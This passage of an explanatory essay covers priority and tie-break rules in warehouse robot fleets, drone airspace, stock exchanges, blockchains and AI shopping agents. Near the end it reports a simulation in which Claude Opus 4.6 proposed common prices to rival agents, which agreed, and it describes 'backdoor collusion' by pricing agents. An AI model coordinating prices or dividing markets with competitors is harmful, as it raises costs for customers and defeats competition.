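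Zhu and Lin suggest that the edges of the map cause the problem. A robot with a wall on its right cannot follow an instruction to step right, so it needs a different one. Warehouses have many walls and shelves, so an operator may need to publish a map of exceptions with its traffic rule. However, the experiment covered only two robots, one small map, and rules that always prescribe the same action in the same situation. Robots that can remember, signal or randomise might manage with a single rule for every location.

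The robots also had to detect each other early enough. In another test, they headed straight for their destinations until they saw each other. Workable plans existed for only 8 of the 1,260 pairs of destinations when the sensors reached one cell, but for all of them when the sensors reached two. A robot that sees only one cell ahead can drive into an empty cell at the same moment as an unseen robot on the other side.

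### Evidence from larger fleets

In the largest of the recent comparisons, a system called GNGW, which reserves points on the map and has robots give way to each other locally, eventually stopped working. Cao simulated 300 robots of three types over three days, with lost messages and occasional two-minute stoppages. The comparison also included Cao's own planner, SCALE, and an earlier planner by Bonetti and colleagues, CAEH.

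| System | Throughput | Average wait before a robot sets off |
|---|---|---|
| SCALE | mostly 40–55 tasks a minute | 28 s |
| CAEH | about 30–35 tasks a minute | 51 s |
| GNGW | peak of about 35, near zero after 42 hours | 69 s |

GNGW completed less than 40% of the tasks because its robots could not recover from the deadlocks that built up. CAEH needed several interventions to clear conflicts it could not solve. The simulation released 80 tasks a minute, more than any of the systems could complete, so the differences might be smaller at a less busy site. Cao also ran SCALE with 100 real robots for three days. They completed about 30,000 tasks, but Cao did not test another system there for comparison.

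Part of SCALE's advantage comes from changing which robot goes first. Robots rarely keep exactly to a timetable, so a controller may preserve only the planned order, letting each robot enter a crossing after the one ahead of it has left. One delayed robot can then hold up many others. SCALE can reverse the order of two robots if neither has started the affected movements. In tests with groups of 50 robots, this reduced the average time to finish from 793 to 648 seconds. Another method that changed the order but looked less far ahead averaged 756 seconds and made more than twice as many changes.

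Bonetti and colleagues report up to 11% higher throughput than a conventional rule-based system, an industrial method and a planner based on priorities. One of them works for the automation firm TecnoFerrari, whose software they used. Throughput also depended on the number of vehicles, peaking at ten in the medium-sized layout.

| Vehicles | Tasks per hour | Deadlocks in about ten hours |
|---|---|---|
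| 5 | 178 | 0 |
| 8 | 246 | 1 |
| 10 | 283 | 4 |
| 12 | 242 | 13 |

An operator with twelve vehicles could therefore gain about 17% by removing two of them, which is more than the largest gain from better coordination.

Robots can also learn to handle deadlocks. In Müller's simulations, learned behaviour outperformed rule-based methods in complex, congested layouts, especially when the robots trained together but acted separately. Rule-based methods remained competitive in layouts with more room because they need less computing. But robots from rival firms would not normally train together, so they might learn incompatible ways to clear the same jam.

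### VDA 5050: a shared interface without a priority rule

Many sites buy robots from several makers. VDA 5050 is a message format that lets one fleet controller direct them all. Two German industry associations publish it, the VDA for carmakers and the VDMA for machinery makers. IFL, the Karlsruhe institute that leads its technical development, says in *What is the VDA 5050?* that users adopt the format to avoid depending on a single supplier.

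Version 3.0, which the associations released in April 2026, supports robots that plan their own routes. Its specification, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), excludes traffic management logic, including prioritisation and deadlock resolution. The fleet controller has to detect and clear deadlocks, but its supplier decides how. The specification's "priority zones" encourage robots to choose routes through certain areas but do not determine which robot goes first.

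The most useful part for a narrow aisle is the "release zone", which a robot may enter only with the controller's permission:

1. Robot A requests access before it reaches the zone.
2. The controller grants, queues or rejects the request. If A receives no permission in time, it stays out.
3. The controller can set an expiry time for the permission and extend it later.
4. A reports that it is using the permission until the whole robot and its load have left the zone, and then removes its request.

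If B requests the same aisle, the controller can queue the request, which means only that a decision is pending. One supplier's controller might then let robots in by order of arrival and another's by load, and both could comply with the standard.

A robot can also lose its permission while inside the zone. Depending on the zone's settings, it then stops, continues or leaves. By default it stops and reports an error, which would block a narrow aisle, so "continue" or "leave" is usually a better setting there. If the controller withdraws a permission, it has to treat the permission as still valid until the robot confirms the withdrawal, so a lost message should not lead the controller to admit a second robot too early.

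Robots that plan their own routes can send them to the controller to help it manage traffic, a feature VDA (2026) calls "path sharing". In some zones, a robot also needs approval for its path. It can propose several alternatives and choose among those the controller approves. Robots don't have to support every type of zone, but they have to list the ones they support. A site with older robots may therefore need another way to control access to its aisles.

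A shared controller also doesn't guarantee that everyone has the same information. *World-Model-Aware Responsibility Allocation in Heterogeneous Logistics Systems* (Markaj, Jobs and Gehlhoff, 2026) simulates two vehicles heading for the same transfer point. The controller's outdated information showed the point as ready, so it sent both vehicles there and they deadlocked. In a second run, the first vehicle took over the decision once it was close enough to check the point with its own sensors. It corrected the controller's information, the controller held the second vehicle back, and both completed their transfers. The paper repeats this with VDA 5050 messages, but it still tests only one scenario, with thresholds set by hand.

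### Open-RMF: negotiation between fleets

VDA 5050 works best if all the robots at a site can take orders from one controller. Open-RMF, an open-source system for coordinating fleets, lets each fleet keep its own controller. The fleets enter their planned routes in a shared schedule. When two routes conflict, software acting for each fleet negotiates. Each fleet in turn proposes a route, and the other looks for one that fits around it. A separate program, the judge, then chooses one of the workable combinations, for example the one that finishes earliest.

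The negotiation resembles prioritised planning with several rankings. In the corridor with the bay beside cell 4, the fleets would find that the robots can pass if A goes first but not if B does. With the bay beside cell 3, neither initial proposal works. But a fleet can reject a proposal and suggest alternatives, so the fleets might still find the solution in which one robot waits.

The site's operator chooses the criterion the judge uses, such as favouring emergency tasks, and that criterion becomes the site's priority rule. Each fleet depends on the others to propose workable routes and follow the ones the judge chooses. Some fleets' software can only pause and resume its robots or report their positions, so the other fleets have to plan around them.

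### Delivery drones

Delivery drones from different operators also share space without a common fleet controller. Before a flight, an operator reserves a volume of airspace for a certain time. Two flight plans conflict if they overlap in both space and time. In European "U-space", which is airspace set up for organised drone traffic, special operations such as police, rescue and medical flights have priority. Requests with equal priority are handled first come, first served. If one drone has reserved a corridor from 10:00 to 10:05, another that wants it from 10:03 has to leave later or choose a different route.

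First-come reservation is clear if all operators use the same record of who filed first. But it rewards them for booking early and for booking more time than they need. If each drone takes two minutes to cross a corridor but its operator reserves ten, the corridor's capacity falls from 30 flights an hour to six.

Reservations don't settle every encounter in the air, because wind can delay a drone and many crewed aircraft do not file plans with the drone system. Part 107, the main set of US rules for small drones, requires a drone to give way to all other aircraft. The rule is clear when a drone meets a helicopter. But a drone is also an aircraft, so when two drones meet, the rule taken literally requires each to give way to the other and provides no tie-break.

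Giving way also requires a drone or its pilot to detect the other aircraft. In August 2025 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed separate rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight. Drones would give way to crewed aircraft that broadcast their position by a signal the drones can receive, but in many areas they would have priority over crewed aircraft that don't.

### Central control or shared rules

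A central controller needs far more computing than a simple rule on each robot. In Cao's warehouse, planning paths for 100 robots took 0.7 to 1.8 seconds, well within each ten-second cycle. Bonetti and colleagues gave their planner half a second, and with twelve vehicles in the medium-sized layout, it found a solution in time in only 29% of cases. Rules take more work to set up, however, because experts have to configure them extensively for each plant, as Bonetti and colleagues point out.

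If a central controller fails, the entire fleet can also stop. Under VDA 5050, a robot that loses its connection continues to the last point the controller released, and it may block an aisle if it stops in one. Robots that carry a shared priority rule could still decide among themselves which goes first, but Cao's simulation suggests that they also need a way to clear the jams that build up.

*No Need to Stop the Fleet* (Ogorelysheva, Howar and Chen, 2026) proposes closing only a small area around a hazard, such as a broken-down robot, instead of stopping the entire fleet, which can be the usual response. Robots already inside the area stay there, while those far enough away drive around it anticlockwise. The paper proves that robots on the detour won't collide if they were following collision-free plans and keep a minimum distance from each other. A clockwise rule would work equally well,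 but firms that share a space would need to choose the same direction, because robots with opposite rules would meet head-on along the edge of the closed area.

Rival owners have another reason to be wary of a central controller, since its operator might favour its own robots. In the aisle game, an operator whose robots always went first would get 3 per meeting and leave a competitor with 1. The competitor might still stay, since having no rule would be worse. A public rule and a record of the controller's decisions would make such favouritism easier to prove. For example, if each fleet should go first half the time, a fair controller would let a given fleet go first in 30 or fewer of 100 meetings only about once in 25,000 such samples.

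A site can combine both approaches by having the controller apply a published rule, which the robots also use if they lose contact. The changeover is dangerous if only one robot is offline. Suppose the controller has just let B into the aisle from the north, while A has lost its connection at the southern end. If A immediately applied "northbound first", it would drive in and meet B head-on. The two robots would be following different sources of instructions, as the two crews above Überlingen were.

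Permissions that expire can prevent this. Suppose each permission lasts 30 seconds, robots leave the aisle before theirs expires, and the controller stops issuing new ones for the aisle once it detects that a nearby robot is offline. It then instructs the robots still connected to use the published rule after the last permission has expired. If A waits 30 seconds plus the time the controller takes to detect the lost connection, no robot can still be in the aisle with an old permission. From then on, all the robots at the aisle apply the same rule.

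## Priority in markets

A stock exchange already combines a central computer with a published priority rule for deciding which order trades first. Rival firms' trading programs send orders to the exchange, and none can get ahead of others by ignoring the rule, because the exchange's computer carries out every trade. If clear priority rules reduce conflict anywhere, they should do so on an exchange.

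### Price-time and pro-rata priority

A limit order specifies how much its owner wants to trade and the worst price the owner will accept. Orders that cannot trade immediately wait in a list called the order book. Under price-time priority, which most exchanges use, the order with the best price trades first, and among orders at the same price, the earliest order trades first. The main alternative is pro-rata sharing, which divides a trade among the orders at the same price in proportion to their size.

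Suppose five sellers are waiting when a buyer asks for 250 shares.

| Seller | Arrived | Price | Shares offered | Sold under price-time | Sold under pro-rata |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10:01 | 20.02 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10:02 | 20.01 | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| C | 10:03 | 20.01 | 300 | 140 | 150 |
| D | 10:04 | 20.01 | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| E | 10:05 | 20.00 | 50 | 50 | 50 |

E arrived last but asks the lowest price, so it sells all its shares under both rules. The buyer still needs 200, and B, C and D together offer 400 at the next price. Under price-time priority, B sells all its shares, C sells the 140 the buyer still needs, and D sells nothing. Under pro-rata sharing, each of the three sells half of what it offered. A arrived first but sells nothing under either rule, because it asks too much.

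Pro-rata sharing still needs a tie-break. CME Group's *CME Globex Matching Algorithm Steps*, the rulebook of a large American futures exchange, works through a trade of 50 contracts. The exchange rounds each share down and, in this example, gives nothing to orders that would receive fewer than two contracts. Three contracts are left over. For some products they go to the earliest order, and for others the orders that received nothing get one each, starting with the largest.

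Under the exchange's first-in-first-out rule, an order goes to the back of the queue if its owner raises the quantity or changes the price or account number. If raising the quantity didn't move the order back, a trader could reserve an early place with a tiny order and enlarge the order once a buyer appeared.

These details prevent disputes when two sellers ask the same price and there is only one buyer. The exchange uses only its own record of when orders arrive, so the sellers' clocks don't matter. Its computer handles messages one at a time, so two orders cannot tie. A trader whose order arrives too late receives a failure message, and nobody has to intervene.

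The record is not perfectly fair. In *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) found that in about 4% of races between traders on the London Stock Exchange, the winner's message reached the exchange slightly after the first loser's but was processed first because of small random delays inside the system. The rule is still unambiguous, because it goes by the order in which the computer processes messages.

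### What each rule rewards

The main objection to such rules is that once traders know exactly what puts an order first, they may compete over that instead.

Under pro-rata sharing, sellers compete on order size. D wants to sell 40 shares but sold only 20. If it offers 90 instead, the three sellers offer 450 in total, and D sells 40 of the 200. B and C then sell less, so they have reason to inflate their orders too. Inflating an order is risky, because a bigger buyer could take all 90 shares when D wanted to sell only 40.

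Some exchanges mix the rules to reward something more useful. In one version in CME Group's *Supported Matching Algorithms*, the first order to improve on the best available price trades ahead of the others, and the rest share pro rata. Designated traders can also receive a fixed percentage of each trade in return for agreeing to keep offering prices. Another version first fills orders from the buyer's or seller's own group of institutions. This rule is as precise as the others, but an outsider whose order arrived earlier may think it unfair.

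Under price-time priority, a trader can get ahead by offering a better price, which helps the other side of the trade. Traders who offer the same price compete to be first, and that competition causes problems.

### The race for speed

Suppose a trading firm offers 100 shares at 20.00, and public news raises their value to 20.05. The firm sends a message to cancel its offer, while five other firms, just as fast, send orders to buy at the old price. The exchange has to process one of the six messages first, so the cancellation succeeds only one time in six. On average, the seller loses 4.17 and each of the other five firms gains 0.83. Traders call this sniping or latency arbitrage, where latency is the delay before a message takes effect.

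A firm slightly faster than the rest would win 5 every time instead of 0.83 on average, so each has a reason to buy faster equipment. If they all do, each again has a one in six chance of winning, and the money they spent has gained them nothing. The carriers who marked every parcel urgent had the same problem. The seller also has to recover its losses, so it quotes worse prices to ordinary investors.

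Cramton, Budish and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, blame the design of the exchange for this. They studied brief price gaps between a contract on the S&P 500 share index and a fund that tracks the same index. Traders became faster at exploiting these gaps. According to a summary by the Richmond Fed, the typical gap lasted 97 milliseconds in 2005 and 7 milliseconds in 2011, but the profit from them stayed the same.

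The proposed remedy is the frequent batch auction. The exchange collects orders for, say, a tenth of a second, then matches them all at once at a single price. In the example, the seller has the rest of that tenth of a second to cancel. A rival that is five microseconds (millionths of a second) faster gains from its speed only if the news breaks in the last five microseconds of the batch, which happens about one time in 20,000. If the seller fails to cancel, the five buyers still have to outbid each other, which pushes the price towards 20.05. In Markets Media's summary of the argument, the auction makes traders compete on price instead of speed.

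Other designs change how a batch ends. Farmer's *Review of the benefits of a continuous market vs. randomised stop auctions* considers auctions that stop at a random moment, so traders cannot aim for the last microsecond.

### Measuring the races

For years nobody could say how common such races were, because ordinary market data record only the orders that trade or wait in the order book. They show who won a race but not who else tried. Aquilina and colleagues obtained the exchange's complete message records, including failed attempts to buy, sell or cancel. Their sample contained 2.2 billion messages, covering the 350 largest British shares over 43 trading days in autumn 2015, according to NBER's *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*.

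"Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading 'Arms Race'" reports about 537 races a day for each of the 100 largest shares, or roughly one a minute. The winner most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 microseconds. Races made up about 22% of the trading volume in these shares, and six firms won 82% of them.

The average race was worth only about £2, and the winner lost money in about a fifth of races. But with 537 races a day in each of 100 shares, the total came to more than £100,000 a day. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races cost everyone else 0.53 basis points of the value traded outside races, or about 53 pence on a trade of £10,000. Investors in their sample paid just over 3 basis points in trading costs, so removing the races would lower those costs by about 17%. They estimate that about $5 billion a year is at stake in share trading worldwide.

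The London figures are reliable because they come from the exchange's own records. The worldwide figure is weaker because it extrapolates to every stock market from nine weeks of data on one exchange, and those data are now eleven years old. One of the paper's three authors, Eric Budish, also helped to propose batch auctions. The races clearly do happen, though, and they happen under a rule that leaves no doubt about who goes first.

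### The case for continuous trading

Defenders of continuous trading reply that batch auctions have their own drawbacks. Traders must wait until a batch ends to learn whether they have traded, and the exchange needs another way to divide shares among orders at the final price. *Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022), by Citadel Securities, a large trading firm with an interest in the outcome, points out that dividing shares pro rata would give traders a reason to send bigger orders. Competition would then move from speed to size, as it did for D.

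The theoretical case for batch auctions is also conditional. *Frequent Batch Auctions and Informed Trading* (Eibelshäuser and Smetak, 2022) models firms that can lose money both to faster rivals and to better-informed investors. In this model, batch auctions lower trading costs if there are no better-informed investors. Real markets have some, so this result alone does not show that batch auctions would lower costs there.

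On March 23, 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange switched from holding auctions about every five seconds to continuous trading, which provided a rare test of the two systems. Citadel Securities compared the year before with the year after and found that the number of shares on offer near the market price more than doubled, prices became steadier, and investors saved between 550 million and 1.36 billion Taiwan dollars a year.

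Some of these figures are less impressive than they look. The value traded grew 95% in Taiwan and 80% in Hong Kong, and the firm reports the difference of 15 percentage points as an extra 15% rise in trading volume. If Taiwan had kept pace with Hong Kong, its volume would have been only about 8% lower than it was. The estimate of investors' savings uses short-term price swings as a stand-in for trading costs, since auctions have no quoted gap between buying and selling prices.

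Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko (2021), in *On the Effects of Continuous Trading*, studied the same switch and found that trading became more expensive. They compared Taiwan's 100 largest shares with shares in South Korea, which had responded similarly to the pandemic. After the switch, prices moved further against firms that had just traded, as would happen if faster rivals were trading against their outdated offers. Other parts of the trading cost fell, but by less. Costs rose mainly in the busiest shares, with no net change in the less active ones.

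The two analyses are partly compatible, because more shares can be on offer further from the best price even as ordinary trades become more expensive. Indriawan and colleagues have stronger evidence on trading costs, because they measured costs more directly and their results held over several periods, including some well away from the start of the pandemic. But neither analysis tests the original proposal. Taiwan's auctions were about fifty times as long as a tenth of a second, so traders had to wait far longer than they would under Cramton and colleagues' proposal.

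Indriawan and colleagues also suggest why exchanges rarely adopt batch auctions. Trading volume rose in Taiwan after the switch to continuous trading, probably because sniping generates trades, and exchanges earn more when volume is higher. Whoever chooses a priority rule may therefore gain from the conflict it produces.

### Selling a place in the queue

Another way to deal with the race is to sell priority openly, as blockchains do. A blockchain is a shared record of transactions kept by many computers. On Ethereum, one of the largest, a computer called a validator adds a new block of transactions every twelve seconds. Users can attach a tip, called a priority fee, and validators generally favour the transactions that pay them most.

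A block resembles a batch auction because it collects transactions over a period. However, the transactions take effect one after another rather than at a single price, so a place near the front is still valuable. Suppose two trading agents notice that a token is on sale for 100 less than its value, and only the first to buy will profit. If one offers a tip of 5, the other can offer 6, and they can keep raising their tips until the tip takes up almost all of the winner's profit.

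In 2019 Philip Daian and colleagues described programs on Ethereum bidding against each other for priority. A losing bidder's transaction could still end up in the block, where it failed but took up space and incurred a fee. Much of the bidding has since moved to private auctions. Specialised firms assemble whole blocks and offer to pay validators to use them, so losing bids no longer need to take up space in the public record.

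In one respect, selling priority wastes less than racing for it. Two equally fast firms competing for a prize of 100 might each spend up to 50 on equipment that is no use to anyone else. In an auction, the winner pays the money to a validator, who can spend it on something useful. Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, used to process transactions in order of arrival, which encouraged traders to invest in speed. In April 2025 it began auctioning an express lane in one-minute slots, and everyone else's transactions now wait an extra 200 milliseconds.

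The weakness is that the highest bidder may want the place in order to exploit someone. If a program detects that a user is about to buy a large number of tokens, it can pay to buy some just before the user, raising the price for the user, and sell them just after. In the loading-bay auction, agents bid to avoid late fees, so the highest bid came from the agent with the most to lose by waiting. Here the bidder may have no need for the tokens, and its bid may reflect only the profit it expects to make at the user's expense.

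### Buying agents that take the first offer

Software agents that shop for people can create a race for speed even when no rule calls for one. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft in which language models act for both customers and businesses. A customer's agent might have to find a restaurant with a certain dish and outdoor seating. It searches the listings, messages businesses, receives priced proposals and pays for one. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses.

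Every model in the study strongly favoured the first proposal it received, choosing it between 60% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business. Third proposals rarely won. The preference was weakest when OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was hiring contractors, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time. The advantage came from answering first rather than from list position, since the leading models chose about equally among three identical businesses in different positions on a list.

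Choosing the first offer is a serious fault if a better one is about to arrive, though it does a customer no harm when the offers are identical. A separate test suggests that the agents did lose by choosing early. When the search returned 100 results instead of three, customers' gains fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, by 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the longer list led agents to contact more unsuitable businesses, so more of the early proposals were poor. Newer models may wait for more offers, and the simulated agents had no chance to learn from earlier purchases.

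If real buyers' agents behave this way, sellers will invest in faster replies before better offers. Suppose one seller answers in 0.2 seconds with a price of 12, and another answers in 0.9 seconds with a price of 10. An agent that takes the first offer pays 12. A marketplace could prevent this by holding all proposals for two seconds and then delivering them together, much as a batch auction does. It should also shuffle them, because position affects some models' choices. Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, chose the third business on the list in 57% of restaurant searches and 67% of contractor searches.

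### Two claims on the last pallet

A marketplace also needs a rule for when two buyers want the same item. Suppose a wholesaler has one pallet of printer paper left, and agents A and B, acting for different firms, both see "1 in stock". If the wholesaler's software checks the stock and reduces it in two separate steps, both agents can pass the check before either purchase registers, and both then hold a confirmation for the same pallet. The software therefore has to check the stock and reserve the pallet in a single step that nothing can interrupt.

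The next problem is deciding when a claim begins. A may send its claim first but have it arrive later because its connection is slower. If the claim counts from when A sent it, the wholesaler has to trust A's clock, and A has a reason to set that clock back. The wholesaler's system should instead number claims in the order it records them, as an exchange does with orders.

The buyer then needs a little time to arrange payment. A hold reserves the item meanwhile, and a clear rule sets when the hold ends. The table shows a sixty-second hold.

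| Seconds | Event | Status of the pallet |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | The system records B's claim | Held for B until 60 |
| 0.2 | The system records A's claim | A is next in line |
| 60.0 | B has not paid | Held for A until 120 |
| 61.0 | B's payment arrives | The system refuses it |
| 75.0 | A pays | Sold to A |

B may have sent its payment at 59 seconds and object to losing the pallet. The rule should state that the payment has to reach the wholesaler by the deadline, and the first confirmation should give that deadline by the wholesaler's clock. B can then pay early enough to allow for delays. The payment company should not take B's money until the wholesaler accepts the order, or B will have paid for a pallet that belongs to A.

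Messages can also go missing. If the wholesaler records B's claim but the confirmation never arrives, B may send the claim again. Each claim needs its own reference number, so that the system treats the second message as a repeat and returns the original deadline. If B gives up and buys elsewhere, A waits for the rest of the minute for a pallet B no longer wants. B should therefore be able to cancel a claim without having received confirmation.

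When holds are free, agents have a reason to claim things they may not want. An agent comparing five wholesalers could place a hold with each and then buy from one, locking up the other four pallets for up to a minute. An agent could also keep renewing its hold to stop a rival from buying. A small deposit would discourage both, and an agent whose hold lapses should go to the back of the line.

The wholesaler could do without holds and sell to whoever pays first. This is simpler and suits cheap goods that are easy to replace. But agents would again compete on speed, and an agent that has already booked a lorry may lose the pallet while it is paying. The wholesaler could also collect claims for one second and draw lots, so that a slightly faster connection gives no advantage.

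None of these rules works if the wholesaler lists the pallet on two marketplaces that keep separate records. Each marketplace can correctly give a hold to its first claimant, so two agents again have valid confirmations for one pallet. Both marketplaces have to check the same stock record before they give a hold.

### What the commerce protocols settle

Several companies have published protocols that let agents from different developers do business. Bansal and colleagues describe the main ones up to late 2025. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents exchange messages. Google's payment protocol, developed with more than 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal, uses cryptographically signed "mandates" for purchases by agents.

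On this description, the protocols govern communication and authority to pay. A signed mandate can prove that A's owner authorised A to buy a pallet, but B can have an equally valid mandate for the same pallet, and the signatures don't show which agent should get it. The message format for warehouse robots has the same limit.

The Agentic Commerce Protocol, which OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced in September 2025, leaves decisions about priority to the merchant. The buyer's agent submits an order, and the merchant's system accepts or declines it. One merchant can therefore reserve an item at checkout and another only on payment, so an agent cannot assume that one merchant's rule applies at another.

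Magentic Marketplace has the same gap. Its agents can search, send messages, propose orders, pay and receive replies, but they cannot reserve anything. A hold would be easy to add, because agents ask the marketplace which actions it supports and would not need a new version of the protocol. An older agent that could not use holds would still be at a disadvantage, since newer agents could reserve the last item while it was deciding. The marketplace could place a hold automatically whenever an agent starts to pay. Merchants could also publish the length of their holds and the order of competing claims in a form that agents can read.

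### When coordination harms the customer

Sellers' agents can coordinate too, and their success may be bad for everyone else. Suppose two sellers each pay 10 per item. When they compete, they charge 11 and sell 100 items a month each, for a monthly profit of 100 each. If each keeps to its own half of the customers, both can charge 15 and make a profit of 500. One of them could break the arrangement by charging everybody 14, which would raise its profit to 800 for a month, but after that they would compete again.

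Let *δ* be the probability that the market continues for another month. Keeping to the arrangement pays better if

500/(1 − *δ*) > 800 + 100*δ*/(1 − *δ*),

which holds when *δ* is above 3/7, or about 43%. The robots that took turns in the widened aisle relied on the same kind of threat. It makes cooperation stable in both cases, but here the sellers' gains come out of their customers' pockets.

Pricing programs can arrive at such arrangements without instructions to collude. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews evidence that independent agents reach prices above the competitive level, both in the laboratory and in real markets. This may happen because learning programs stop experimenting too soon. A program that gets poor results from a few trials of low prices may abandon them without learning that they would be profitable.

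The real-world evidence they cite comes from German petrol stations. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose after stations adopted pricing software, but only at stations with local competitors. Where two stations shared a market, margins rose only if both had adopted the software. This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition, since software that only cut costs or predicted demand better should also have helped a station that adopted it alone. The researchers had to infer which stations used the software from changes in how the stations set prices.

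Language models can divide a market as well as raise prices in it. In simulations by Ryan Lin and colleagues in 2024, models that could each sell several products came to specialise in different ones, which reduced competition for each product. In February 2026 the testing company Andon Labs reported explicit price coordination in a simulated contest between vending-machine businesses. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common prices to its three competitors, which agreed and raised theirs. Its instructions were to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so the result shows what a capable agent may do under strong pressure to earn, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use.

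Rival firms may also get their agents from the same developer. Hadfield and Koh warn of "backdoor collusion", in which the developer sells them agents that are good at keeping prices high together, so the firms need never speak to each other. A related concern arose over RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025 the US Justice Department proposed a settlement that would bar the software from using competing landlords' current private data to set its recommendations.

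Sharing a priority rule is different from colluding. The exchange rule leaves all five sellers free to ask any price, and any of them can move ahead by asking less. Collusion removes that freedom or makes it unprofitable to use. Two robots that agree on who enters an aisle spare others a jam and make nobody outside it worse off, whereas two sellers that agree on who may serve a customer deprive that customer of a second offer. Publishing the rule helps outsiders check whether it is collusive, but a published agreement to divide customers would still be collusion.

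Taking turns is harmless in an aisle, but firms that take turns to submit the lowest bid for public contracts are rigging the bids. This would be easy to disguise if buyers' agents always accepted the first offer. Without agreeing on prices, two sellers could agree to alternate who replies first from one customer to the next, and describe this as a way to reduce message traffic. Each would then win every second customer at a price of 15. A marketplace that delivered both offers together would remove the benefit of replying first, and the sellers would again have to compete on price.
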